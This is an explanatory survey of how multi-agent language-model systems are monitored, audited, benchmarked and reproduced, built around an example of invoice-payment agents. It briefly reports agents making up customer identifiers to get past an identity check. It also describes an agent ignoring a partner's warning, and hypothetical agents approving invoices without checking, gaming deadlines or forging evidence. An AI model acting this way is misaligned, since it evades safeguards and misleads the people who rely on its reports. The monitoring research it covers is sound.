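According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, ordinary temporal logic can express "an alarm fires within k steps" but has no natural way to express a limit on the rate of false alarms, because that requires counting.

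### Stopping an action before it happens

A verdict of false after the Payer has sent the money is useful for an audit, but it doesn't stop the payment. To do that, the monitor must judge the Payer's request before it reaches the bank. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, presents software called AgenticRV that connects monitors to LangGraph, MCP and A2A. Ferrando proves that it prevents every unsafe action if:

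- every action passes through a point where the software can hold it;
- the software handles actions one at a time, so that the monitor knows exactly what has already happened;
- the monitor rejects every action that would violate the requirement;
- a rejection, or a failure of the monitor, always blocks the action.

A blocked attempt can also cause the monitor to reject later requests that are valid. Suppose the Payer tries to pay too early and the software blocks the request. If the monitor treats the attempt as a payment, it enters the Violated state and stays there, so it will also reject the Payer's second attempt after the Checker has approved the invoice. Restarting the monitor after each rejection isn't a general solution, because it could erase approvals that are still valid. Ferrando instead has the monitor check each new request against the completed actions, while a separate log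 keeps the rejected attempts.

The monitor also needs the right information. Ferrando makes this precise with the condition

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⇒ b(τ) = b(τ′)

where τ and τ′ are two possible histories, obs gives what the monitor sees of them, and b gives the correct verdict. If two histories look the same to the monitor, the correct verdict must be the same for both.

Ferrando tested how missing information affects monitors, using an agent that handled computer incidents and needed approval before sending a report about one. The agent made eight requests to send reports, six of them unsafe. With full information, the monitors blocked all six and allowed the other two. When Ferrando removed the labels that linked approvals to incidents, the monitor allowed a report about one incident based on an approval for another. When the monitor could see only the reporting tool and not the approvals,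 it blocked both safe reports.

Dropping events can also distort time limits measured in steps. If an approval is valid for six steps and the monitor ignores some of the agent's actions, an old approval will look recent.

The delays were short. A simple one-step LangGraph program took 0.22 milliseconds to run without AgenticRV and 1.33 milliseconds with AgenticRV and one monitor. A protected tool call took 0.30 milliseconds without monitors and 1.17 with eight. But these monitors returned a verdict immediately without analysing anything, so the figures measure only the delay from connecting them.

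### Checks before, during and after a run

Dantas and colleagues classified 38 studies of language-model agents by when the agent's behaviour is checked. Nine had no definite time for the check. The table shows the others.

| When | Studies | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 15 | AgentProof checks workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second | Can't check plans that an agent makes during the run |
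| During the run | 8 | AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents | Guarantees cover only one step or a few |
| After the run | 6 | Agent-SafetyBench scored 16 agents on 2,000 test cases, and none exceeded 60% | Too late to prevent harm |

A company can combine these checks. Before the run, it could check that every path to a payment in the workflow passes through the Checker. AgentProof tested 18 workflows and found that 55% failed a rule about human approval. During the run, a monitor could block unapproved payments, and afterwards an auditor could look for patterns across many invoices.

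Few researchers report how much their runtime checks slow agents down. Dantas and colleagues compared six systems, and only AgentSpec had a measured delay, which was milliseconds per rule. None of the 38 studies reported how the checks affected the total time for a task.

A monitor can also warn of a violation before it happens. ProbGuard learns from earlier runs how likely an agent is to move from one state to another, and uses this to estimate the risk of a violation. In tests of autonomous driving, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds. With household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. The warning times probably don't carry over to payments, because a Payer can send money in a single step, while a car may approach a collision gradually.

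### Translation, cost and scale

Most people state requirements in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into formulas. Dantas and colleagues report low success rates for GPT-4o and a fine-tuned model on a planning language. For LTL, they report higher rates of 44.4% to 86.1%, depending on how much help the model got with ambiguous requirements.

Newer results vary widely. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a translator whose formulas were grammatical in 93.7% of cases but had the right meaning in only 27.8%. It still did better than the general models it was compared with, but these were old ones such as GPT-4o. In *LTLGuard* (2026), a small model's accuracy rose from 31.4% to 67.1% when software enforced the grammar and supplied relevant examples. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that current models got most of its benchmark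 right or nearly right with only a few examples in the prompt. Formula difficulty probably explains part of the variation. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), success fell as formulas got larger and contained more nested time operators.

The remaining errors can be serious. In the August benchmark, models often reversed "if … then" statements. The same mistake would turn "only approved invoices get paid" into "all approved invoices get paid". A monitor for the second rule would run without an error message but would not flag unapproved payments. The company could catch this by testing the monitor on a few short traces with known verdicts, such as the sequence Idle, Submitted, Paid.

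Checking can also leave work unfinished. In one study of customer-service tasks that Dantas and colleagues discuss, a safety system blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, they often made up customer identifiers to get past the identity check, then got stuck repeating failed attempts. The study calls this loss of completed work the "verifier tax". It tested only two fairly small open models, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger ones.

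Enforcing rules doesn't always reduce the number of tasks agents complete. Agent-C steers the language model towards a permitted action while the model is still writing its tool call. This raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and the share of tasks it completed from 66.1% to 70.6%. This suggests that when the software blocks the Payer, it should offer a permitted next step, such as asking the Checker for a decision.

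Checks before a run scale worse than monitors. Because of the state-space explosion, the verified systems in the survey handled plans of only 5 to 30 actions. A monitor follows a single run, so its work per action need not grow with the plan's length.

With several agents, the monitor must also put their events in order. If two agents act at about the same time on different machines, their messages may reach the monitor in either order. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) shows how to build monitors whose verdicts don't depend on the order of independent events. AgenticRV instead assumes a central log that fixes the order, so a supplier and a customer would need to agree on who runs the log.

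### iCORE: who owes what work, and what shows it was done

The approval monitor can establish that the Checker approved an invoice, but not whether anything supports that approval. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, propose a record called iCORE that covers this too. Its state is X = (G, Q, Π):

| Part | What it records | Payment example |
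|---|---|---|
| G, the cooperation graph | Agents' actions and the things they produced, in order | The Checker opens invoice 17 and the order, then writes a comparison |
| Q, the obligation graph | Each piece of work, its status, who is responsible, and how it relates to other work | "Check invoice 17" belongs to the Checker; "pay invoice 17" depends on it |
| Π, the audit map | Which action changed which piece of work, how, and on what evidence | The comparison justifies marking the check as accepted |

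A piece of work in Q has one of eight statuses: open, ready, blocked, closed, submitted, accepted, rejected or invalid. "Closed" means the agent has finished, while "accepted" means the work has also passed validation. Obligations in Q resemble commitments, but they arise from the task and need not be promises to another agent.

The audit map has three components, Π = (π, ω, κ). π links each action or product to the work it affects, ω names the operation (such as assigning or verifying), and κ stores certificates that support the change. If the Checker writes "invoice checked" without opening the order, G contains the message, but the Checker has no valid certificate, so iCORE doesn't allow Q to show the check as accepted.

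Zhang and colleagues use this record to measure two properties. Work is *sound* if actions and valid evidence support every current claim about it that could affect a decision. An assignment is *stable* if no other available agent would be better for the work by more than a tolerance ε. The quality score is the average of the two:

quality = ½ (share of work that is sound + share of assignments that are stable)

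The shares can give important work more weight. If four pieces of work are equally important, three are sound and all four are well assigned, the quality is ½ (0.75 + 1) = 0.875.

If the work is sound at the start and the software accepts only changes with valid evidence, all later states are sound too. The score also gives a lower bound on expected task performance when it is above ½:

expected performance ≥ 2(p − ε)(quality − ½)

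Here p is a value that at least one available agent reaches on every piece of work. With the experiments' settings, p = 0.65 and ε = 0.05, a quality of 0.85 guarantees a performance of only 0.42. This guarantee holds only if performance is a weighted sum over the pieces of work, the validation catches every relevant fault, and the estimates of agents' abilities aren't too high.

A program called iCORE-Audit reads the record and intervenes when an agent makes an unsupported claim, another agent would be clearly better for a task, work stalls, or quality falls below a threshold. It sends a diagnosis to the agent responsible for the repair, then checks the proposed repair by comparing quality before and after. It locks the set of work used for this comparison before the check, so that an agent can't raise the score by deleting difficult work.

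Zhang and colleagues tested iCORE in 540 controlled episodes and 108 with a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Three agents worked together on small structured tasks, many with deliberate faults. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| System | Quality, controlled | Task performance, controlled | Quality, language model | Task performance, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four systems without the full record | 0.738 | 0.671 | 0.683 | 0.495 |
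| iCORE, observing only | 0.684 | 0.638 | 0.586 | 0.356 |
| iCORE-Audit | 0.799 | 0.789 | 0.850 | 0.667 |

Task performance is more convincing evidence than the quality score, because iCORE-Audit works directly to raise that score. Compared with observing only, audits raised performance by 0.151 in the controlled episodes and 0.310 with the language model. Keeping the full record didn't help by itself. Observing only did worse in every column than the best of the four simpler systems, though this comparison is demanding because it takes the best result in each column separately.

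The language model was tiny by current standards and chose among a limited set of candidate actions, so the study provides little evidence about strong agents with more freedom. Zhang and colleagues also assume that all agents share a goal and don't act strategically. But a supplier's Analyst might forge the evidence, and if the validation accepts the forgery, iCORE will treat the work as sound.

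### Finding failures from the pattern of messages

iCORE needs a list of operations, validation rules and estimates of what each agent can do. The Dynamic Interaction Graph (DIG) needs much less. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DIG to Heal*, record only when each agent was active, which messages it produced, who received them and what happened to them. A recipient can use a message, leave it for later, forward it or discard it. The software needs no access to the agents' prompts or reasoning and doesn't have to understand the task. It looks for seven patterns:

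| Pattern | What happens | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination | An agent submits the final result while work remains | Return it with a note about the open work |
| Missing termination | No work remains, but nobody submits a result | Tell the agents that the work is finished |
| Orphaned event | A message has no recipient | Return it to the sender |
| Deadlock | Work remains, but no agent is active | Send a new message to all agents |
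| Excessive rerouting | Agents keep forwarding a message without using it | Add a warning to the message |
| Cross-lineage aggregation | An agent receives results from unrelated parts of the task | Add information about their origin |
| Repeated subproblem solving | Several agents solve the same part | Add a note about the possible duplication |

Yang and colleagues compared agents with and without these repairs, with ten runs per setting. In a task that could be split into independent parts, the repairs reduced the error, which counts missing and duplicated work, in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, the error was almost zero either way. With six equally capable agents and a moderate workload, the error fell from 0.100 to 0.017, but with twice the workload it fell only from 0.850 to 0.775. In a task with steps that depended on one another, the error fell by 44% for equally capable agents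 and by 18% for agents with different abilities. The results varied so much between runs that the exact percentages are unreliable.

The repairs often took extra time. In one setting, runs took 43 seconds with repairs and 33 without. But in a single case with 20 agents, the group finished within 70 seconds with repairs and had no result after 120 seconds without them. DIG detected more failures when it was repairing them, partly because the agents kept working instead of submitting an incomplete result.

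In the payment example, DIG could detect that the Checker and the Payer were each waiting for the other. But it would probably miss the endless loop of returns, because the agents use each message and produce a new one. It would also miss a careless approval, since the messages look the same whether or not the Checker opened the order. iCORE could detect the careless approval if its rules required a comparison as evidence.

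### What logs leave out

All these methods depend on what the software records. If the Payer has its own bank login, it can make a payment that no monitor detects. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes monitors that can at least report when the visible events will never be enough to reach a verdict. But to use one, the designer must know which facts are hidden, and the company may not know about the login.

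In October 2026, a startup called Action State released tools with which each company keeps a signed history of its agents' transactions. The signatures make later changes to a record detectable, and two companies can compare their histories to find conflicts and gaps. But Action State's founder said that preserving a record doesn't establish that it is accurate or that it includes every action (Gillin, 2026, *Startup Action State launches tools for verifying interactions between AI agents*). If the Checker records "goods received" for a delivery that never came, the signature proves only that the Checker made the claim. Comparing histories may expose the false claim if the supplier's history has no delivery, but not if the supplier's agent records the same false delivery.

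Even if the records are complete and accurate, the rule may not express what the company wants. Suppose the company requires a decision within 48 hours so that suppliers don't have to wait. A Checker could meet every deadline by refusing every difficult invoice in the last hour, and the monitor would report no violation.

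## Do benchmarks measure cooperation or only task success?

A monitor can establish that agents kept to a rule, but not how well they work together. Researchers usually assess that with benchmarks, most of which score only the finished result. A team can get a good result because one member does everything. Suppose the Analyst compares each invoice with its order before submitting it, while the Checker approves whatever arrives. If the Analyst is careful, the team gets nearly every payment right and scores about the same as a team with a good Checker. The company would discover that the Checker isn't checking only when it paired this Checker with a careless Analyst.

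### What a test of cooperation needs

To measure cooperation, a benchmark needs tasks that require more than one agent, or at least reward having several. Many popular benchmarks have few such tasks. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) examined 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks that researchers often use for teams of agents. In GAIA, which tests general assistants, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, 98% of the tasks consisted of a single job or mostly serial steps. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, 74% did. On such tasks, a second agent can do little except wait or repeat the work.

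A team's score also means little without the score of a single agent with the same computing budget. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of eight agents with a single agent on ten software projects. The team completed 16.0% of the groups of requirements and the single agent 8.2%. But the team used 45.2 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per run, about thirteen times the single agent's 3.4 million. These figures don't show how the single agent would have done with the team's budget.

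The test should also include partners the agents haven't trained with, because a supplier's Analyst will work with many customers' Checkers. It should measure how the agents interact, or the careless Checker will go unnoticed.

### Working with unfamiliar partners

Researchers first studied these problems in games. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and share what they know through a limited number of hints. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare soups in a shared kitchen. DeepMind's Melting Pot, released in 2021, tests agents in groups with unfamiliar members. The agents often have mixed motives, as in the dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues gave to language models.

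Agents often learn such games through self-play, in which they practise with copies of themselves. The copies can settle on a private code. Two Hanabi agents might use the hint "red" to mean "play your oldest card", which works until one of them meets an agent with a different code. To detect this, researchers use cross-play. They train the same kind of agent several times from scratch, then pair agents from different training runs. The scores might look like this (the numbers are invented, and 25 is the maximum in Hanabi):

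| | Partner from run 1 | Partner from run 2 | Partner from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent from run 1** | 24 | 3 | 5 |
| **Agent from run 2** | 3 | 23 | 4 |
| **Agent from run 3** | 5 | 4 | 25 |

The self-play score (the average of the diagonal) is 24, and the cross-play score (the average of the other cells) is 4. A benchmark that paired agents only with their own copies would show almost perfect cooperation.

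People are unfamiliar partners too. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, tested four Overcooked agents whose developers had trained them to work with strangers. In one kitchen, neither cook can make a soup alone. In the other, cooperation helps but either cook can manage without it. The average scores were:

| Agent | Cooperation optional, with a copy | Cooperation optional, with a person | Cooperation required, with a copy | Cooperation required, with a person |
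|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 76 | 200 | 57 |
| MEP | 100 | 50 | 140 | 44 |
| HSP | 120 | 41 | 100 | 61 |
| FCP | 60 | 23 | 80 | 35 |

Every agent scored lower with people, but the agents' unfamiliarity with their partners may not be the main reason. Nearly two-thirds of the participants had never played Overcooked. In seven of the eight comparisons, the agents did at least as well with software that imitated human players as with their own copies. A low score with a new partner can therefore mean that the partner is slow, so a cross-play test should also report how well each partner does in other teams.

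### Measuring who relies on whom

Biswas and colleagues wanted to know how much the cooks actually used each other's work. They describe each action a by its preconditions, pre(a), the facts that must hold before it, and its additions, add(a), the facts it makes true. An earlier action aⱼ by one agent and a later action aᵢ by another are interdependent if

add(aⱼ) ⊆ pre(aᵢ)

so that the first action supplies something the second needs. For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. In the payment example, *approve* makes "approved" true, and *pay* requires "requested" and "approved".

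Some exchanges, such as passing an onion back and forth, achieve nothing. An interdependence is *constructive* only if the object ends up in the state the goal requires, such as in a finished soup, and no agent gets it back in the same state they had it in before.

COLE and HSP both scored 120 when paired with copies of themselves in the kitchen where cooperation was optional. But COLE cooperated much more, averaging 10.2 constructive interdependencies to HSP's 1.8. In teams with people, the correlation between score and constructive interdependence was 0.81 where the kitchen required cooperation and 0.19 where it didn't. The task score is thus a reasonable substitute for a measure of cooperation only if nobody can succeed alone.

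The agents also ignored most offers of help. In the optional kitchen, they failed to complete 70% to 98% of the exchanges that people started, compared with 37% to 41% in the other kitchen. Biswas and colleagues paired the agents with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter for them. COLE ignored 89% of these offers and still scored 36, while HSP and FCP ignored all of them and scored 0.

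However, more exchanges aren't always better. Two cooks who sensibly use separate stations may exchange nothing, and Biswas and colleagues deliberately exclude this kind of teamwork from their measure. When they rewarded agents for constructive exchanges during training, the number of exchanges rose but task performance stayed about the same. The measure also doesn't assess the quality of an exchange. If the Checker approves an invoice without opening it and the Payer pays, that counts as much as a careful approval.

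A company could add a simple test by replacing the Checker with a program that approves everything. If the team's score hardly changes, the benchmark isn't measuring what the Checker contributes.

### How teams of language models score

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) was among the first benchmarks to score language models' collaboration separately from their results. Its tasks range from writing research proposals and building structures in Minecraft to bargaining and the deception game Werewolf. Teams get credit for milestones they reach on the way to the goal. In March 2025, GPT-4o-mini had the highest average task score, though the models tested are now long out of date. Having agents plan improved milestone achievement by 3%. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, notes that adding agents sometimes lowered performance.

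AgentsNet, also from 2025, requires cooperation by using problems from distributed computing. In one, each agent in a network must choose a colour that differs from its neighbours' colours, but it can exchange messages only with those neighbours. The models of the time did well in small networks and worse in larger ones.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses programming tasks in which two agents each add a different feature to the same program. Each agent works on its own copy, sees only its own assignment and can message the other. Software then merges their changes, and the pair passes only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. As a baseline, one agent builds both features. In January 2026, GPT-5 passed 48% of the 652 tasks alone and 28% as a pair, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 47% alone and 26% as a pair.

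Splitting the work doesn't have to cause such a loss. Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. The agents' messages explain part of the difference. They reduced conflicting edits but had no significant effect on success, because agents agreed on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes one agent warning another not to add a certain section because it would cause a conflict. The other agent replied that it would add the complete section, and then added it.

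Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent acted as if its partner's clearly announced work didn't exist. Broken promises caused 32% of the failures and poor communication 26%. This breakdown is more useful to a designer than the pass rate, since a commitment that software can check might prevent a broken promise but wouldn't help an agent that ignores its partner's plans.

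### Newer models and a faulty benchmark

In May 2026, the benchmark's site, CooperBench (2026), published results for GPT-5.5. Du and colleagues later audited the tasks and concluded that 183 of the 652 were unfair. In one, a parameter is named *compress* in the description but *compression* in the test. In another, the program must print the exact words "Editing failed", which are not in the description. The table gives the results before and after removing the 183 tasks.

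| How GPT-5.5 worked | All 652 tasks | 469 tasks after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| One agent builds both features | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| Two equal agents with shared version control | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| A lead and a member with a shared task list and notes | 61.8% | 74.4% |

The audit raised every score but didn't change their order. Two equal agents still did worse than one, though by much less than in January. The structured team did better than a single agent, but its success wasn't due to cooperation alone. After the member finished, the lead typically worked alone for another two minutes, combining both features and testing the result. The runs also didn't record each set-up's token use, so some of the team's advantage could come from extra computation.

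Du and colleagues have a stake in the audit because they also tested their own system, Relic. Its agents propose rules after repeated failures, and software enforces the rules the group adopts. Relic passed 79.1% of the remaining tasks, but it used Claude Opus 4.6, so comparing this result with GPT-5.5's isn't fair. On 47 tasks where all the agents used Claude Opus 4.6, Relic passed 28, a single agent 26 and an ordinary pair 13. Relic's lead over the single agent could easily be chance, but its lead over the ordinary pair is less likely to be.

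Relic also offers some evidence on whether an earlier group's rules help new agents with a new project. Du and colleagues found that the new agents passed 25.4% of the tests without the rules, 34.6% when they could read the rules and 41.2% when software also enforced them. The advantage of enforcement is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points.

MAC-Bench (November 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison between one agent and several. Each of its 48 tasks has between three and ten substantial parts that depend on one another, and every system gets the same limit on tokens. Chen and colleagues tested a single agent and four multi-agent systems with GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek-Flash, both with extended reasoning switched off. No system completed more than three tasks, or 6.25%. They also measured the average share of each task's goals that a system achieved:

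| System | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 17.7% | 21.9% |
| Meta-Team | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| Best of the other three teams | 9.7% | 7.7% |

Even Meta-Team's small lead may have come from adapting itself on practice tasks before the test, rather than from teamwork. Its agents also often failed to coordinate. On nine business tasks, they satisfied only 35.6% of the dependencies between parts, mostly because an agent never produced what another needed. In one task, different agents booked volunteers for training and filled in their calendars, and the dates disagreed for six of the 20 volunteers. Each agent's work could look finished when checked separately.

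*CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for teams of simulated robots, likewise scores coordination separately from success. Messages between robots generally helped, but less than letting one planner see everything all the robots saw.

A company can't assume that the most capable model will cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models from 2025 in groups of ten, in a task where agents lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3-mini achieved 50% of the best possible result and the more capable o3 only 17%. Across the eight models, capability hardly predicted cooperation, though eight is too few to rule out a connection. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested newer models and measured how often agents coordinated through a shared memory without being told to. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 50 valid trials and Claude Sonnet 5 in two of 50,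 but the much smaller GPT-5 nano did so in 45 of 49.

### When several agents beat one

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When to Use Subagents* that a task's structure determines whether it is worth dividing. They graph the steps an agent takes, drawing an arrow from one step to a later one if the later step would go noticeably worse without the earlier one's information. A *bridge edge* is an arrow whose removal splits the graph in two. Because only that arrow connects the two parts, different agents can handle them and pass a single result across.

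This can save a lot of reading, because an agent normally rereads its whole history at every step. If each earlier step counts as one unit, an agent that takes T steps reads T(T − 1)/2 units, or 4,950 for 100 steps. If a bridge edge divides the task in half, two agents read 1,225 units each. The result that crosses the bridge adds at most 50, for a total of about 2,500. Yuan and colleagues prove that a split at a bridge edge never increases the total amount of reading. The proof assumes that the designer knows all the steps in advance and that agents don't summarise their histories.

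Since real agents don't know their steps in advance, Yuan and colleagues built a system called SAIGE that predicts bridge edges during the run and creates a new agent only where it expects one. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the scores were:

| Benchmark | One agent | Three other multi-agent systems | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 77.1 | 69.1–73.1 | 75.1 |
| NL2Repo (writing a complete software project) | 54.1 | 45.4–52.3 | 53.3 |
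| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 52.8 | 50.9–54.2 | 55.7 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 62.3 | 62.8–67.2 | 74.4 |

A single agent did best on the two programming benchmarks, where the steps depend closely on one another. Multiple agents working together usually did better on research and everyday tasks, which have more bridge edges. The researchers analysed the tasks' structure after the runs, so the results fit their explanation but don't test it as a prediction.

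SAIGE also wrote nearly three times as many tokens as the single agent on the research tasks, although it read slightly fewer. Total token use was similar on the everyday tasks, so extra computation is less likely to explain the 12-point gain there.

Adding agents helped only up to a point. On the everyday tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Yuan and colleagues changed the maximum number of agents:

| Maximum number of agents | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
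|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 62.5 | 69.3 | 71.8 | 67.3 | 64.0 |

These tasks have an average of 2.8 bridge edges, which would divide them into about four parts, leaving a fifth agent with no separate part to work on. The decline started earlier in CooperBench's closely connected programming tasks, where success in a small test from January 2026 fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

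Other results show that programming doesn't always favour a single agent. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.9 with subagents and 88.8 without. The difference could be due to extra computation, if the subagents brought any, or to chance, since repeated runs vary. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026), two set-ups gave different results on 39 of 100 tasks before their coordination features became active.

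### What a score and a proof each establish

Suppose the three payment agents handle 970 of 1,000 test invoices correctly. If the test invoices are a random sample of the company's invoices, the company can conclude that the agents would handle roughly 96% to 98% of all its invoices correctly. It can't conclude that the Payer never pays without approval, even if this never happened in the tests. A proof can establish that the Payer never does this in the model, but it doesn't show how many invoices the agents get right.

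Small benchmarks support only rough estimates. The best result in MAC-Bench was three successes in 48 tasks, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 17%. But a single failure can be very informative. One unapproved payment during a test would show that the real system departs from the model used in the proof.

A benchmark is contaminated if a model saw the tasks or their solutions during training. Its scores are then less informative, because the model may remember an answer that it couldn't have worked out. In a test of cooperation, remembered answers can also look like teamwork, since two agents that remember the same published solution may write compatible code without paying attention to each other. Khatua and colleagues tried to prevent contamination by avoiding software from two well-known benchmarks and writing new features. But the tasks and many recorded runs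 are now public, so newer models may have trained on them.

In Xia and colleagues' tests, Claude probably recalled its solution to the dining philosophers problem from training. The model checker's result is just as valid as it would be for an original design, but Claude's success is only weak evidence that it could design a protocol for an unfamiliar problem.

A benchmark that covers a narrow range of scenarios gives limited evidence about others, even when its tasks are new. Khatua and colleagues expect their findings to apply wherever agents with partial information compete for roles or resources. However, they tested pairs of agents that ran on the same model, wrote software, and had no reason to deceive each other. A supplier's Analyst may run on a different model and profit from a forged invoice. To learn how its Checker would handle such an agent, a company would have to test it with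 other companies' agents, including some with a reason to cheat.

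## Why are ad hoc multi-agent systems hard to replicate and their failures hard to trace?

Suppose a company reports that its payment agents handled 85% of a set of difficult invoices correctly, and a customer who repeats the test gets 80%. The difference may be due to chance, a newer version of the language model, or a setting that the company never wrote down. These explanations are hard to tell apart in an ad hoc system because the agents' behaviour depends on prompts, custom code and the default settings of the framework (agent-building toolkit) the developers used. Similarly, when a payment goes wrong, the company may be unable to work out which agent caused it.

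### What has to stay the same

To repeat a run, the customer would have to hold all of these fixed:

| Ingredient | How a change could affect the payment agents |
|---|---|
| Model version | The provider updates the Checker's model under the same name, and it starts refusing more invoices |
| Sampling settings | A higher temperature makes the Checker pick less likely words more often |
| Prompts | The framework adds instructions to the ones the developers wrote |
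| Tools and data | The bank interface returns a different balance |
| Memory | The Checker remembers a supplier from an earlier test |
| Message order | A correction reaches the Checker after its decision instead of before |
| Retry rules | The Payer tries again after a timeout and pays twice |
| Framework defaults | A new release allows fewer turns, so the agents stop before they reach a decision |

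*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 355 papers on building agents and points out that a change to a prompt, model or interface can alter behaviour that developers had already accepted.

A saved snapshot of a run can omit information needed to reproduce it. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved snapshots of tasks in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed rule chose the actions, so no language model could cause any differences. Runs continued from the restored snapshots differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases with a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 of 24 with a 20% rate. The snapshots didn't record the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the tools failed at different moments. Once that position was restored too, all 24 runs matched the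 original. Comparing copies made from the same snapshot would not have revealed the fault, because they agreed with one another even before it was fixed. Comparing final scores wouldn't have helped either, because the scores never differed.

### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output. With hosted models it often doesn't, because computers round the result of each addition and the order of additions therefore matters:

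```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6
```

A model performs billions of arithmetic operations for each token. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This changes the results only slightly, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and the text then continues differently. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because these differences don't come from random numbers. A company that runs an open model on its own hardware can use software that keeps the order of additions fixed, though this usually makes the model slower.

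One changed word seldom matters in a single answer, but in a group of agents it becomes part of the next agent's prompt. If the Analyst writes "about 1,000 euros" instead of "1,000 euros", the Checker may return the invoice, and the agents then exchange messages that had no counterpart in the first run. Suppose each model call has a probability ε of differing in a way that matters, independently of the others. The chance that a run of n calls departs from the original is

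1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1%, this is about 6% for six calls and 63% for a hundred.

Systems that adapt through training can vary more from run to run, because they can settle on different collaboration structures. For this reason, *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) reports results from three separate training and test runs. The private codes in Hanabi are an earlier example of such variation from multi-agent reinforcement learning.

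### How many runs a comparison needs

Since some variation will remain, the company and the customer have to compare success rates over many runs. The usual formula for the number of runs of each system is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 80% and 85%,

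n ≈ 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 900

So the comparison needs about 900 runs of each system. With 100 runs of each, the chance of detecting the difference would be about 15%. It takes about 200 runs of each to tell 80% from 90%, and about 25,000 of each to tell 80% from 81%.

Testing both systems on the same invoices can reduce the number needed. If one system succeeds and the other fails on 15% of the invoices, about 470 invoices are enough to detect the same five-point difference. But the formulas assume independent cases, and running 90 invoices ten times each tells the company less about new invoices than running 900 different ones. Repeated runs still help measure how much the agents vary from run to run.

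The easiest kind of replication is to recompute published results from saved data. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did this for a study of how agents summarise long histories. Two of the six tables didn't match exactly under an unsupported version of the program that runs the analysis code, but all six matched under a supported version. Rerunning the agents is harder, because an outsider can't restore a hosted model that its provider has changed or withdrawn. A general finding can still hold without the original components, as Knight and Leveson's did when Ron and colleagues used AI agents instead of student programmers.

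### How teams of agents fail

In 2025, researchers published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which they derived from 150 traces. It has 14 kinds of failure, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* summarises in three groups:

| Group | Examples in MAST | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Agents depart from their task or role; nobody defined when to stop | The Analyst and the Checker send an invoice back and forth forever |
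| Misalignment between agents | An agent ignores another's input; a conversation starts over | The Payer overlooks the Checker's request to wait |
| Task verification | Nobody checks a result, or the check is wrong | The Checker approves without opening the order |

Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They therefore applied the labels consistently, although the sample was small. But consistent labels may not identify the causes of failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the MAST study found verification failures were also frequent in successful runs.

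Larger collections suggest that broad categories of failure are easier to find than rare types. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. Random samples of 50 runs contained every broad category but only 81% of the detailed types on average, and it took 2,000 runs to reach 99%. One of the rarest types, an agent misreading a tool's output, could be very expensive if the tool is a bank interface.

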